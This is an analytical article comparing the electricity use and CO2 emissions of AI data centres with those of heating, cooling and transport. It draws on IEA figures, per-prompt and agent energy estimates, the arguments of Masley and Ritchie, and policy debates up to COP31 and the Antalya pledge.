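# Is the Energy Spent on AI Justified While Heating, Cooling and Transport Emit More?

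## What AI, heating, cooling and transport emit

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres, buildings full of computers that also handle email, video streaming, online banking and most other digital services. Many of the power stations that supply these buildings burn coal or gas, so using AI adds carbon dioxide (CO2) to the atmosphere. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated in its April 2026 report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* that data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. Its central projection for 2030 is about 950 TWh, around 3% of world electricity demand.

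About a third of the 2025 total, 155 TWh, went to data centres built mainly to train and run AI models. That is roughly 0.5% of the electricity the world generated, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Campaigners, journalists and researchers have warned that the spread of data centres could slow or even reverse the shift to net-zero emissions, as Gabbatiss (2025) reports in *AI*, a set of charts for the climate news site Carbon Brief. A common reply is that cars, boilers and air conditioners emit far more, and that anyone worried about the climate should start there.

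### Worth and priority

That reply treats two separate questions as one. The first is whether the benefits of AI outweigh the harm from its emissions. The second is whether people who want to cut emissions should spend limited money, political attention and skilled labour on AI's emissions or on larger sources.

Whether an energy use is worth its emissions is a separate question from whether cutting those emissions should be a priority. Hardly anyone doubts that heating a hospital is worth the gas, but replacing its boiler may still be an excellent use of a climate budget, because a heat pump could supply the same warmth with lower emissions. Conversely, someone may think that a good deal of AI output, such as automated spam, is not worth any emissions and still conclude that a campaigner would do more good by spending a year on boilers.

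Judging whether AI's energy use is worthwhile requires knowing what the energy is used to achieve and how much harm a tonne of CO2 does, which economists express in money as the social cost of carbon. Deciding which sector to prioritise requires knowing how many tonnes a given effort would avoid in each sector, and how soon. Ranking sectors by their total emissions settles neither question. A tonne from a data centre warms the planet as much as a tonne from a lorry, however much each sector emits. But a sector's total does limit how many tonnes can be avoided there, so the totals are a sensible place to begin.

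### Units, carbon intensity, and where the fuel burns

A kilowatt measures power, the rate at which a machine uses energy. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh, and the world generated about 31,800 TWh of electricity in 2025. The 485 TWh that data centres used averages about 55 gigawatts over the 8,760 hours of a year, which is the full output of about 55 large nuclear reactors. Fuel statistics often use the exajoule (EJ), which equals about 278 TWh.

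Carbon intensity links electricity to emissions. It is the CO2 released per unit of electricity, usually in grams per kWh, and the arithmetic is a single multiplication:

emissions = electricity used × carbon intensity

A coal plant emits roughly 1,000 grams of CO2 per kWh, so one TWh of its electricity produces about a million tonnes (1 Mt). A modern gas plant emits around 400 grams per kWh, while wind, solar and nuclear plants emit almost nothing as they run. A grid mixes all of these, and its average emission factor is its total emissions divided by the electricity it supplies. This average can differ a good deal from the marginal factor, which is the emissions added by one additional kWh.

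Most emissions from cars and boilers are direct, meaning that the machine itself burns the fuel. Nearly all of a data centre's operating emissions are indirect because they come from the power stations that supply its electricity. Air conditioners also cause indirect emissions through the electricity they use, and they leak refrigerant gases, many of which trap far more heat than CO2 does. Scientists convert these leaks into the amount of CO2 that would cause equal warming, usually over a century, and write the result as CO2e.

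### The sector totals

The agency estimated transport's direct emissions at nearly 8,000 Mt in 2022, about three quarters of them from road vehicles. Burning petrol or diesel releases about 250 grams of CO2 per kWh of energy in the fuel, so the 6,000 Mt from road vehicles corresponds to about 24,000 TWh of fuel. The agency's 2022 report *The Future of Heat Pumps* attributed about 4,000 Mt a year to heating buildings, a tenth of the world total, including emissions from power stations and district heating plants. Heating accounts for nearly half of buildings' energy use, or about 17,000 TWh.

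Cooling buildings uses about 3,000 TWh of electricity a year, according to *For the first time in history, cooling buildings is overtaking heating them* (Winer, 2026), which draws on the IEA's latest annual outlook. If each kWh emits about 430 grams, the average for data centres, cooling causes around 1,300 Mt of emissions a year. Jason Woods and colleagues estimated a similar 1,130 Mt from electricity in a 2022 *Joule* paper on humidity and air conditioning. They attributed roughly another 820 Mt of CO2e to leaking refrigerants and to making and shipping air conditioners.

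The IEA's *AI and climate change* put data centres' indirect emissions at about 180 Mt in 2024, or 0.5% of the 35,000 Mt that the world emitted by burning fuel.

| Source | Energy use per year | Emissions per year | Kind of emissions, and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road transport | about 24,000 TWh | about 6,000 Mt | Direct, 2022 |
| Other transport (air, sea, rail, pipelines) | about 8,000 TWh | about 2,000 Mt | Direct, 2022 |
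| Space and water heating | about 17,000 TWh | about 4,000 Mt | Direct and indirect, around 2022 |
| Cooling of buildings: electricity | about 3,000 TWh | about 1,300 Mt (estimate) | Indirect, latest figure for electricity |
| Cooling of buildings: refrigerant leaks | none | up to about 820 Mt CO2e | Includes manufacture and shipping of the units; 2022 paper |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | about 180 Mt | Indirect; energy 2025, emissions 2024 |
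| AI-focused data centres | 155 TWh | about 60 Mt (estimate) | Indirect; 2025 share of 2024 emissions |

Road transport emits roughly a hundred times as much as AI-focused data centres. A 1% cut in the emissions of the world's road vehicles would save about as much CO2 as switching off every AI-focused data centre. The gaps in energy and in emissions are not quite the same size, though. Data centres use 2% as much energy as road vehicles and emit 3% as much CO2, since a kWh of today's electricity carries more CO2 than a kWh of petrol. (An electric motor makes up for this by doing more with each kWh, a point that matters below.)

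### From 180 million tonnes to 60 million

The IEA's figure of 180 Mt covers every kind of work that data centres do, and the agency gave no matching total for AI. One can estimate it in four steps:

1. All data centres caused about 180 Mt of indirect emissions in 2024.
2. AI-focused data centres used 155 of the 485 TWh in 2025, and 155 ÷ 485 = 0.32.
3. Suppose that a kWh emits as much in an AI-focused data centre as in any other.
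4. Then AI's part is 0.32 × 180 Mt = 58 Mt, or roughly 60 Mt.

The figure of 60 Mt is an estimate, and its main weakness is that it mixes data from different years. AI-focused data centres increased their consumption by 50% in 2025, to 155 TWh, so they must have used about 103 TWh in 2024. That was a quarter of the 415 TWh that all data centres used that year, and a quarter of their 180 Mt of emissions is 45 Mt. For 2025, applying the 2024 carbon intensity of about 430 grams per kWh (180 Mt divided by 415 TWh) to 155 TWh gives 67 Mt. The estimate of 60 Mt lies between these two results.

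The assumption in step 3 is harder to check. The United States accounts for nearly half of the electricity data centres use, China for a quarter and Europe for 15%. Fossil fuels supply nearly 60% of data centres' electricity worldwide, and coal is the largest single source, mainly because of the facilities in China. If AI-focused data centres cluster on cleaner grids than the rest, their emissions are lower, and if they cluster on dirtier grids, their emissions are higher. At the extreme, generating 155 TWh entirely from coal would emit about 155 Mt.

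Estimates of AI's emissions also depend on what counts as AI. Ordinary data centres run some AI models, and AI-focused ones may do other work. Gabbatiss cites a report prepared for the IEA in which AI accounted for 5 to 15% of data centres' power use in recent years. Applying that share to 180 Mt gives 9 to 27 Mt. But the share describes years before the surge of 2025, and it covers AI computing in any data centre, whereas the IEA's 155 TWh covers all the electricity used by AI-focused data centres. The higher estimate, based on the 155 TWh, is the better guide to the present. Even doubled, it would stay below 0.4% of the world's CO2 from burning fuel.

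### Why such tables mislead

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together as parts of a single total. National and international inventories usually either list electricity separately or divide its emissions among the sectors that use it, so air conditioning and data centres are counted under "electricity" or "buildings". Adding a row for data centres to such an inventory would count the same power station emissions twice. Data centres and cooling also overlap, because data centres have their own cooling plants. Our World in Data notes that estimates of data centres' electricity use include cooling and lighting as well as servers.

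The boundary matters more every year as electric machines replace those that burn fuel. When a driver trades a petrol car for an electric one, total emissions usually fall, but an inventory that lists only direct emissions by sector would show a fall in transport and a rise in power generation. The transport rows above likewise leave out emissions from the power stations that charge electric cars and run trains, whereas the heating row includes emissions from power stations.

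The figures for data centres and transport leave out manufacturing. The 180 Mt for data centres excludes emissions from making chips and from producing the cement and steel in the buildings, and it also excludes the fuel burned in backup generators. The transport figures exclude car factories and the drilling and refining needed to produce fuel. Woods and colleagues included manufacturing in their figure for air conditioners, so that row looks somewhat larger relative to the others than it should.

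Reputable sources also differ widely on how much electricity data centres use. The Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes a yearly statistical review of world energy, included data centres for the first time in its latest edition and gave 788 TWh for 2025, some 60% above the IEA's 485 TWh. Its numbers come from the analysts S&P Global and include cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out. Our World in Data puts mining at 150 to 200 TWh, enough to explain between half and two thirds of the difference. Method probably accounts for the remaining 100 to 150 TWh, which is nearly as much as the IEA attributes to all AI-focused data centres. S&P starts from installed capacity and assumes how heavily operators use it, while the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's consumption more directly. Neither body has published enough detail for an outsider to tell which figure is closer.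 Data centres hold the same place in the ranking with either figure.

Percentages also depend on the denominator. The 485 TWh is 1.5% of the electricity the world generated in 2025, but 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh that the IEA gives for world consumption. Consumption is lower than generation because power stations use some of their own output and power lines lose some. A company's climate report may also show much lower emissions than the IEA would assign to it, because companies often subtract the clean power they have bought under contract, while the IEA's mix reflects the electricity that data centres physically draw.

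Emissions from heating and cooling vary from year to year with the weather. The IEA found in its review of 2025 emissions that a colder winter in advanced economies increased demand for heating, and so the burning of gas. In India, an early and strong monsoon reduced the need for cooling and helped lower the country's emissions. One year's figures are therefore not enough to separate the effects of weather from lasting change.

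### A possible peak, and cooling overtakes heating

World emissions from energy rose by only 0.4% in 2025, held back by the growth of solar power, The Star's *IEA* (2026) reported. Global CO2 emissions might have peaked that year, according to the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November and summarised in Carbon Brief's *IEA* (Evans, 2026). The agency stressed how uncertain the outlook had become amid what it calls the largest energy shock in history, after the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted shipments of oil and gas.

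The IEA expects emissions from power generation to grow by 1% in 2026, partly because expensive gas has led some countries to burn coal instead, and then to level off in 2027. If the world's power stations emit about 430 grams per kWh on average, that 1% is about 140 Mt, more than twice the estimate for AI. For 2025 to remain the peak, other sectors have to cut more than electricity adds. A peak would not stop the warming, because emissions would only stop growing, and the Outlook still projects at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

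The Outlook also finds that demand for cooling in buildings is overtaking demand for heating for the first time. This seems to conflict with the table's figures of 17,000 TWh for heating and 3,000 TWh for cooling, in large part because the agency was measuring useful energy.

Energy can be counted at three stages. Primary energy is energy as first obtained, such as coal and crude oil from the ground or electricity from a wind turbine. Final energy is what reaches the customer, such as petrol in the tank or electricity at the socket. Useful energy is the part that equipment turns into movement, heat or cooling. In 2025 the world used 670 EJ of primary energy, of which 470 EJ reached customers and about 275 EJ became useful energy, according to IEA figures that van der Leun (2026) quotes in *Useful energy demand (IEA)*. Power stations and refineries account for most of the loss before delivery,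 and engines, boilers and other equipment for most of the loss after it. Ordinary statistics don't track energy after delivery, so the IEA estimates useful energy with a model of more than 200 technologies.

The two jobs differ sharply at that last stage. A good gas boiler turns one kWh of gas into about 0.9 kWh of heat. An air conditioner pumps heat out of the room, and can commonly move three kWh of heat with one kWh of electricity. At these rates, the 3,000 TWh of electricity used for cooling delivers about 9,000 TWh of cooling, and the 17,000 TWh used for heating delivers about 15,000 TWh of heat. On these round numbers, heating's lead shrinks from nearly six to one to less than two to one. Part of the remaining lead is hot water, which the heating row includes, whereas the IEA compared the energy needed to warm buildings with the energy needed to cool them. These totals don't show how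 much hot water accounts for, and the IEA's finding that cooling is now overtaking heating rests on its own model. Heating still leads in final energy, as Alvy (2026) also points out in *La demanda de aire acondicionado ya supera a la de calefacción*, a short post on the Spanish blog Microsiervos. Heating also emits more, at about 4,000 Mt against 1,300 Mt for cooling electricity, or about 2,100 Mt for cooling when refrigerants and manufacture are included. A household that replaces its boiler with a heat pump, which works like an air conditioner in reverse, gets the same useful heat from around two thirds less final energy.

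Cooling will also add the most new demand. It has grown by 55% since 2015, and Winer reports that it makes up more than 40% of the growth in the world's energy services to 2035 in every scenario the IEA models. In the main scenario, which is based on policies that governments have announced, electricity for cooling rises by 1,700 TWh to 4,700 TWh in 2035. That increase roughly equals India's total electricity demand today. A variant with stronger and longer heat waves adds another 700 TWh. Demand is rising because many households in hot countries don't yet have air conditioners. About 90% of households in Australia, Japan and the United States own one, compared with fewer than 20% in India and Indonesia. In developing economies outside China, the IEA expects ownership to rise from under 20% now to 32% in 2035 and 45% by mid-century.

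For a ranking of emissions, useful energy is the wrong place to start. The climate researcher Glen Peters defended the older measure in a post on the IEA's diagram of these flows: primary energy is where the coal, oil and gas burn, and their carbon content is well known. Peters (2026) showed how to carry the result forward to the customer:

CO2 ÷ final energy = (CO2 ÷ primary energy) × (primary energy ÷ final energy)

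Dividing 35,000 Mt of CO2 by 670 EJ of primary energy gives about 52 Mt per EJ. Dividing the same CO2 by 470 EJ of final energy gives about 74 Mt per EJ, and dividing it by 275 EJ of useful energy gives about 127 Mt per EJ. The figure rises because energy is lost at each stage, so the same emissions are spread over less energy.

Useful energy is also an imperfect measure, because it can include energy that wasn't needed. Van der Leun gives the example of a heavy electric SUV on a short trip. All the electricity that moves the car counts as useful, though an electric bicycle would have carried the same person with a fraction of it. The problem is worse for computing, because we can't tell from the electricity a chip uses whether anybody needed the answer.

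## The case for putting heating, cooling and transport first

The fullest argument for starting with the large sectors comes from Andy Masley, an independent researcher and writer who taught physics for seven years. Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, wrote in early 2025 for people who felt guilty about asking a chatbot questions, and told them to think about heating, cars and flights instead. He has since extended parts of the argument to AI as a whole. Set out in steps, it runs:

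1. People who want to cut emissions have limited time, money and public attention.
2. They should spend these where they will avoid the most emissions.
3. Heating, cooling, transport and the power grid offer far larger cuts than AI does.
4. Therefore most of the effort that goes into AI's emissions would do more good elsewhere.

Masley's *For the climate, little things don't add up* cites surveys of Americans to show that attention to climate change is scarce. Only 23% have thought a lot about it, and 65% rarely or never discuss it with friends. Masley thinks a warning about chatbots crowds out better advice, because it may be one of the few climate messages a person ever hears.

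To support the second premise, Masley imagines three people who each spend a year trying to cut emissions. Kate joins a committee of 500 that keeps a nuclear plant open for ten more years. Bob goes vegan. Freddy stops using ChatGPT, to which he had been sending 2,000 prompts a day. Masley estimates that Kate's share of the CO2 avoided is 70,000 tonnes, while Bob avoids 0.4 tonnes and Freddy 0.2. Kate's estimate holds only if the campaign succeeds and the plant would otherwise have closed. But even if the campaign had a 1% chance of success, her expected share would be 700 tonnes.

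Masley puts AI low on his list of targets because he estimates that it emitted about 30 Mt of CO2 in 2024, or 0.07% of the world total. His first priorities are cleaner power grids and voting for politicians who will act. Among personal changes, he favours green electricity, electric cars and fewer flights, and his original post also recommends low-carbon heating. He calculates that a hundred chatbot prompts emit less than ten minutes of air conditioning. The estimate of 60 Mt for AI-focused data centres is double his figure, but it would barely change AI's place on the list.

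### Ritchie's narrower conclusions

Hannah Ritchie, head of research at Our World in Data, often appears alongside Masley in this debate. In a May 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), she wrote that she had stopped worrying about individual use of chatbots and that her readers should too. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, she writes that a hundred ordinary questions use about 30 watt-hours, equal to the average American's share of national electricity use for just over a minute.

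Ritchie still sees AI's electricity demand as a challenge for the grids where data centres are concentrated. Data centres use 5% of electricity in the United States, over 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. A few grids therefore serve the whole world's demand, and Ritchie notes that they would struggle just as much to run all the world's kettles or washing machines. In her article for Our World in Data, she says the real test is whether those grids can meet the surge while keeping emissions and local prices under control. Two years earlier, in *What's the impact of artificial intelligence on energy demand?*, she had declined to call AI's demand a "nothingburger" because nobody knew how it would develop.

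The two writers also differ on personal action. Masley holds that one person's emissions never matter on their own, and that changes to the energy system have far more effect than changes in lifestyle. Ritchie agrees that the system has to change, but in *The false dichotomy of systemic and individual behaviour change* (Sustainability by Numbers), she describes individuals as parts of that system who can slow it down if they refuse to change.

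### What one query uses

A watt-hour (Wh) is a thousandth of a kWh. Most estimates for a typical text query lie between 0.24 and 0.34 Wh, but the estimation methods differ.

Google published the lowest figure, 0.24 Wh per prompt, for its Gemini models. According to Couch (2026), *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Google averaged the energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and took the average for the model that served the median prompt. The figure covers idle chips and cooling as well as computation, but not training. Because it is a median, it doesn't show how much energy the heaviest prompts use. Couch also criticizes Google for not disclosing the median prompt's length.

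Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a June 2025 blog post, which Willison reproduces, that an "average query" to ChatGPT uses 0.34 Wh. He gave no method, so nobody can tell what the number includes. The research group Epoch AI calculated 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, assuming a question of under 100 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and an answer of about 500. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* models large and efficient systems and gives a fourth estimate, a median of 0.31 Wh, with half of all queries between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

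A *Washington Post* graphic gave a much higher figure, 140 Wh for a 100-word email. Masley objects in *Replies to criticisms of my posts on ChatGPT & the environment* that to use that much energy, a 10-kilowatt server would have to work on that email alone for 50 seconds, whereas ChatGPT usually answered within a second or two and each server handles many users at once.

Typical figures understate the energy that training adds to each prompt. Masley first divided the 50 gigawatt-hours used to train GPT-4 by about 200 billion prompts, then decided that 50 billion was closer. The lower count gives 1 Wh of training energy per prompt, three times the energy used to answer one. He now estimates a prompt's full emissions at 0.28 grams of CO2, including training, chip manufacture and data centres' dirtier-than-average power. An average American emits about 150,000 times as much in a day.

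By that figure, 1,500 prompts would raise a person's daily emissions by 1%, though Masley rounds this to about 1,000 in *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*. In a July 2026 interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, he put the number at 200 to 1,000 prompts (Bateman and Masley (2026), *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*). The low end implies about 2 grams per prompt, which is seven times his earlier estimate but still very little.

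Long prompts use far more energy than short ones because the computation needed to process a prompt grows roughly with the square of its length. Epoch estimates that a query uses 2.5 Wh with 7,500 words of input and 40 Wh with 75,000 words. The 40 Wh figure is a calculated worst case for GPT-4o and excludes training. It also doesn't measure how often people send prompts that long.

An agent is a program that plans a task and calls a model repeatedly to carry it out. The IEA gives about 50 Wh per agent request when the model also reasons at length, and Our World in Data quotes 1.1 Wh without such reasoning. Both numbers come from the AI Energy Score, a benchmark in which each request involves four to six calls in sequence. The benchmark counts only the energy used by the graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation. Since GPUs take 50 to 60% of the energy in the largest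 data centres, Ritchie doubles the 50 Wh to 100. A direct measurement also supports a large correction. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured a coding agent on software repair tasks and found that GPU readings alone missed about 44% of the system's energy. On that basis, 50 Wh at the GPUs means about 90 Wh for the whole machine.

Even the corrected figure is for a short job. An agent sends its accumulated notes, files and results back to the model at every step, and *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) reports that this re-reading made up 94.8% of the tokens in coding agents' work. The model keeps its earlier computations in a cache, so re-reading a token takes much less energy than processing a new one, though nobody outside the companies knows how much less.

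Couch worked around the gap with prices. Anthropic charges five times as much for a token of output as for a token of new input, and a tenth as much for a cached one. If energy follows price, Epoch's 40 Wh query, with 100,000 tokens in and 530 out, gives:

40 Wh ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) = 390 Wh per million input tokens

A cached token then uses a tenth of that energy, or 39 Wh per million tokens. At these rates, Couch estimated 41 Wh for a median session with the coding agent Claude Code, and 1,300 Wh for a working day with two or three agents running at once. These numbers are rough because, as Couch admits, prices reflect business strategy as well as energy.

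The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather found higher use when he analysed his own logs in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* in August 2026. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, which led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and used about 170 kWh. Estimates from three conversion methods ranged from 70 to 330 kWh. The 170 kWh figure works out to around 150 Wh per prompt, about 600 times Google's median, and 3.0 kWh a day. Ritchie's hypothetical heavy user, who makes 24 agent requests a day at 100 Wh each, uses 2.4 kWh a day.

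### One household's year

The example household heats with gas, drives one petrol car and flies once a year. Each item below covers one year, and both AI items use the data centre average of 430 grams of CO2 per kWh.

- **Light chatbot use.** Ten text queries a day make 3,650 a year. At 0.3 Wh each they use 1.1 kWh, and 1.1 × 0.43 = 0.47 kg of CO2. Masley's fuller figure of 0.28 grams per prompt gives 1.0 kg.
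- **Heavy agent use.** At Hausfather's 3.0 kWh a day, 365 days come to about 1,100 kWh, and 1,100 × 0.43 = 470 kg.
- **Gas boiler.** Suppose it burns 12,000 kWh of gas, an ordinary amount for a British house. Gas releases about 0.18 kg per kWh, and 12,000 × 0.18 = 2,160 kg.
- **Petrol car.** Hausfather's typical American car covers 11,500 miles at 22.2 miles per gallon, so it burns 518 gallons. A gallon releases 8.8 kg, according to YES! Magazine's *Real Life Hacks to Cut Your Carbon Footprint*, and 518 × 8.8 = 4,560 kg.
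- **One return flight.** San Francisco to New York and back is about 8,300 km. At roughly 90 grams per passenger-kilometre, that is 750 kg. Hausfather estimates that contrails and other effects would add at least half as much again.

| One year of | Energy | CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Light chatbot use | 1.1 kWh of electricity | 0.5 to 1 kg |
| Heavy agent use | 1,100 kWh of electricity | 470 kg (170 to 950 kg) |
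| One return flight | jet fuel | 750 kg, without contrails |
| Gas boiler | 12,000 kWh of gas | about 2,200 kg |
| Petrol car | 518 gallons of petrol | about 4,600 kg |

Masley is clearly right about light users. Giving up the chatbot for a year saves as much as driving one or two fewer miles, and even a tenfold error in the energy per query would not change the advice. Masley assumed 3 Wh per prompt in his first post and reached the same conclusion.

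The heavy user's year of agents, however, emits a tenth as much as the car, more than half as much as the flight, and slightly more than Bob saves by going vegan. Hausfather's own figure for the agents is 370 kg, because he uses the cleaner American average of 341 grams per kWh. The gap would shrink further if the household electrified. An electric car using 0.30 kWh per mile would need 3,450 kWh to cover the same distance, only about three times as much as the agents.

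Agents also weaken one of Masley's supporting arguments. He points out that reading the answers to 1,000 prompts would take six and a half hours, and that someone who spends the day reading is not driving. But the model wrote only 0.4% of the tokens in Hausfather's logs, and several agents can work at once while their user does something else, so reading time no longer limits how much energy one person can use.

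### From one user to the whole industry

Masley's claim that little things don't add up is about ratios. If an activity causes one ten-thousandth of each person's emissions, it also causes one ten-thousandth of the world's when everybody does it, because its emissions and the total grow together. He says AI fits this pattern perfectly.

The arithmetic holds only if the personal activity and the world total measure the same thing, but chatbot prompts are a small part of AI. Masley reports that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.28 grams each, they emit 700 tonnes a day, or about 0.26 Mt a year, which is less than 1% of the 30 Mt he attributes to AI. He also writes that 100 prompts a day add 0.007% to an American's emissions, but 100 ÷ 150,000 is 0.067%. The corrected figure happens to match AI's 0.07% of world emissions, but by his own count the average ChatGPT user sent only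 two or three prompts a day.

Ritchie found the same gap by looking at electricity. If people sent chatbots 10 billion queries a day, about the number of searches Google gets, and each query used 1 Wh, a generous estimate, the total would be 3.65 TWh a year. That is only around 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. According to a similar calculation in slides for the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), data centres now use enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

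Nobody outside the companies knows where the other 98% goes. Some goes to training, though even the largest models reportedly take less than 1 TWh each to train. Ritchie thinks the most likely explanation is AI inside other services, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation. She also mentions video generation and business software. Agents could soon account for a lot of it too. Ten million people using agents as Hausfather does would use 11 TWh a year, three times what she allows for all text queries.

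A small personal footprint is therefore no evidence that the industry's footprint is small. It does support Masley's practical advice, because if users' questions cause so little of the load, refusing to ask them will hardly reduce it. In *Oh I'm using more energy*, a reply to Masley, Belshaw complains that companies put AI into so many products that people use it whether they choose to or not. Belshaw wants governments to regulate the companies and thinks blaming users is a poor strategy.

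Some critics call the focus on single prompts greenwashing, comparing it to oil companies' enthusiasm for personal carbon footprints. Masley answers that he was responding to people worried about their own prompts, and that whether AI as a whole is wasteful is a separate question. On that question, he compares AI with other industries. Using a higher estimate of 43 Mt for AI, he calculates that a 2% improvement in cement production would do as much good as stopping every AI service. This is a better argument than the one from prompts because it starts from the industry's total, but it holds only while that total stays small.

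### Large sources and large savings

Masley's second premise concerns the emissions that an effort would avoid, while his evidence for the third is mostly about how much each source emits. A source can emit a lot even if efforts to reduce it would avoid little. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, calculated that eleven changes in how people travel, eat and use energy could in theory cut emissions by 6.53 tonnes per person a year. People who tried them without supportive policies and services typically saved 0.63 tonnes, according to a passage Belshaw quotes in *It's much easier to go carless*. Many live where there is no good bus service, or rent a home whose boiler belongs to the landlord.

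Even that disappointing 0.63 tonnes is more than the heavy agent user emits by running agents all year, so the ranking holds for personal choices. It is less certain for people who influence companies or power supplies. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 0.88 TWh, which causes about 350,000 tonnes of CO2 if the power comes from a gas plant emitting 400 grams per kWh. Replacing a petrol car with an electric one saves roughly 3.9 tonnes a year on Hausfather's figures for California. Transport emits vastly more than AI, but an official who got that one data centre onto new clean power would save as much as replacing 90,000 petrol cars, which the same official may have no way to do.

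Kate's success supports the same point. She prevents so many emissions because she works on electricity supply, the source of nearly all of a data centre's operating emissions. Her example is a reason to prefer collective campaigns to personal restraint, but not to prefer a campaign about boilers to one about data centres.

Masley concedes much of this, including that data centres strain local grids and have led utilities in Georgia, Kansas and Virginia to delay closing old fossil fuel plants or to propose new gas ones. He would rather see cleaner grids and stricter rules for backup power than boycotts. He adds that anything running purely on electricity will be easier to clean up than vehicles and factories that burn fuel. But that could also be a reason to tackle AI's emissions, since the same effort may remove more of them. How much more depends on the cost of each tonne avoided.

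### Worse harms elsewhere

Belshaw's main charge is whataboutism, answering one accusation by making another. A smaller source of emissions is not harmless just because cars pollute heavily, and people who object to AI's emissions may well object to cars too.

Masley replies that everything people do causes some emissions, so they have to compare activities before they can decide what to cut. If such comparisons count as whataboutism, he argues, nobody could tell a cyclist worried about the emissions from cycling to focus on taking fewer flights instead. To those who say that every watt-hour matters, he quotes the physicist David MacKay: "if everyone does a little, we'll achieve only a little".

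This is a good argument about priorities, but it can't show that a lesser harm is acceptable. Masley himself wrote in his first post that a children's hospital may emit more than a cruise ship and still be the wrong thing to cut, and that if chatbots were useless, even their tiny emissions would not be worth it. In a later summary, he wrote that even a useless chatbot would not be worth worrying about, because people waste far more energy in other ways. Both claims can be true, since the first is about whether a chatbot's benefits justify its emissions and the second is about which emissions to tackle first.

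Masley also proposes that an activity is bad for the environment if the world could not avoid the worst effects of climate change if everyone did it. Text chatbots easily pass this test, but it is less clear whether heavy agent use does. If a billion people ran agents as Hausfather does, at today's efficiency and carbon intensity, they would use 1,100 TWh a year and cause about 470 Mt of CO2. That would be 1.3% of the world's emissions from burning fuel, and more than two and a half times what all data centres cause now.

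## The case for acting on AI's energy use early

People who want early action on AI focus on what companies are about to build, whereas Masley ranks sources by what they emit now. They argue that a source is cheapest to change while it is still small, before the construction of power plants that will run for decades. A few companies and regulators make most of the decisions about AI's energy use, whereas replacing the world's boilers means persuading millions of households. Where a government has set a limit on emissions, every new source forces others to make deeper cuts.

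In Oregon, for example, state law already required utilities to supply only emissions-free electricity by 2040. Bob Jenks, who runs a consumer group there, told the Associated Press that the target was hard to meet even without data centres (Levy, 2026, *As gas plants rise to power AI, renewable energy allies are fighting*).

Transport and heating do emit far more than AI. The case for acting early rests on Masley's own test, the number of tonnes of emissions an effort would avoid, but leads to a different conclusion.

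### What its supporters ask for

The most prominent supporter is António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. In London in June 2026 he called on AI companies to publish their carbon, water and land footprints and to run all data centres on renewable power by 2030, according to UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). Disclosure would cost little and would fill gaps in the data, such as what the electricity that doesn't go to chatbots is used for. The power target is far harder to meet. Data centres now use 485 TWh, of which around 40%, or about 195 TWh, comes from non-fossil sources, including nuclear. If demand reaches the IEA's 950 TWh, they will need at least 750 TWh more renewable electricity within four years, over one and a half times their total use today.

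Chris Nelder, an energy writer and podcaster, wants a public debate before companies go much further. In *Data Center Emissions*, Nelder (2026) asks whether AI's benefits justify decades of extra emissions. He estimates these at up to 662 million tons a year in the United States if companies build everything they have planned. He worries most about power plants on data centre sites, because utility regulators generally have no authority over them. Campaigners have spent years getting regulators to make utilities even consider solar farms, and he fears these plants will wipe out their gains.

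Eighty countries have submitted long-term climate strategies under the Paris Agreement. Most of these strategies were conceived before generative AI, and data centres are often hidden within "commercial demand". In *Net zero planning needs an AI update*, Piyush Verma and Andrei Covatariu (2026) call for national plans to treat data centres as a separate sector and to give a range for their future demand, along with the assumptions behind it. Such a forecast needn't count any emissions twice, because it covers only demand. Verma and Covatariu also want governments to count emissions savings from AI only when someone has measured them against a clear baseline.

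Patricia Espinosa, a former head of the UN climate secretariat, and Chris Skidmore, a former British energy minister, are much more hopeful about AI. In the Climate Action Coalition's *Net Benefit AI*, they still stress that what kind of electricity data centres use, when they use it and where they are located matter as well as how much they use. They want international agreements on clean data centres and think upcoming climate conferences should work on them.

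### COP31 and the Antalya pledge

The next such conference was COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Two months earlier, the Common Dreams opinion article *Data Centers Are Surging Energy Demand* (2026) complained that the organisers had left large AI data centres off the agenda.

The complaint proved largely correct. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), a detailed review of the results, has headings for finance, trade, agriculture and methane but none for data centres. Das (2026) reported in *COP31 ends with no major deal* that the conference closed on 22 November without an overarching agreement. The EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries had rejected the hosts' proposed pact, which contained no clear references to curbing fossil fuels.

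Data centres did get attention outside the negotiations. On 16 November, COP31's Turkish presidency and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the voluntary *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*. Signatories agree to raise the share of data centres running on low-emission energy, support reporting of AI's environmental impacts, and allocate the cost of grid upgrades "appropriately". They also affirm that the pledge's objectives "create no new obligations". Governments can choose further options in an annex, including requiring low-emission power for AI "progressively". Guterres had asked for this at all data centres by 2030, but the pledge sets neither a percentage nor a deadline. Signatories will review their progress at each annual conference until 2030, according to the ITU (2026).

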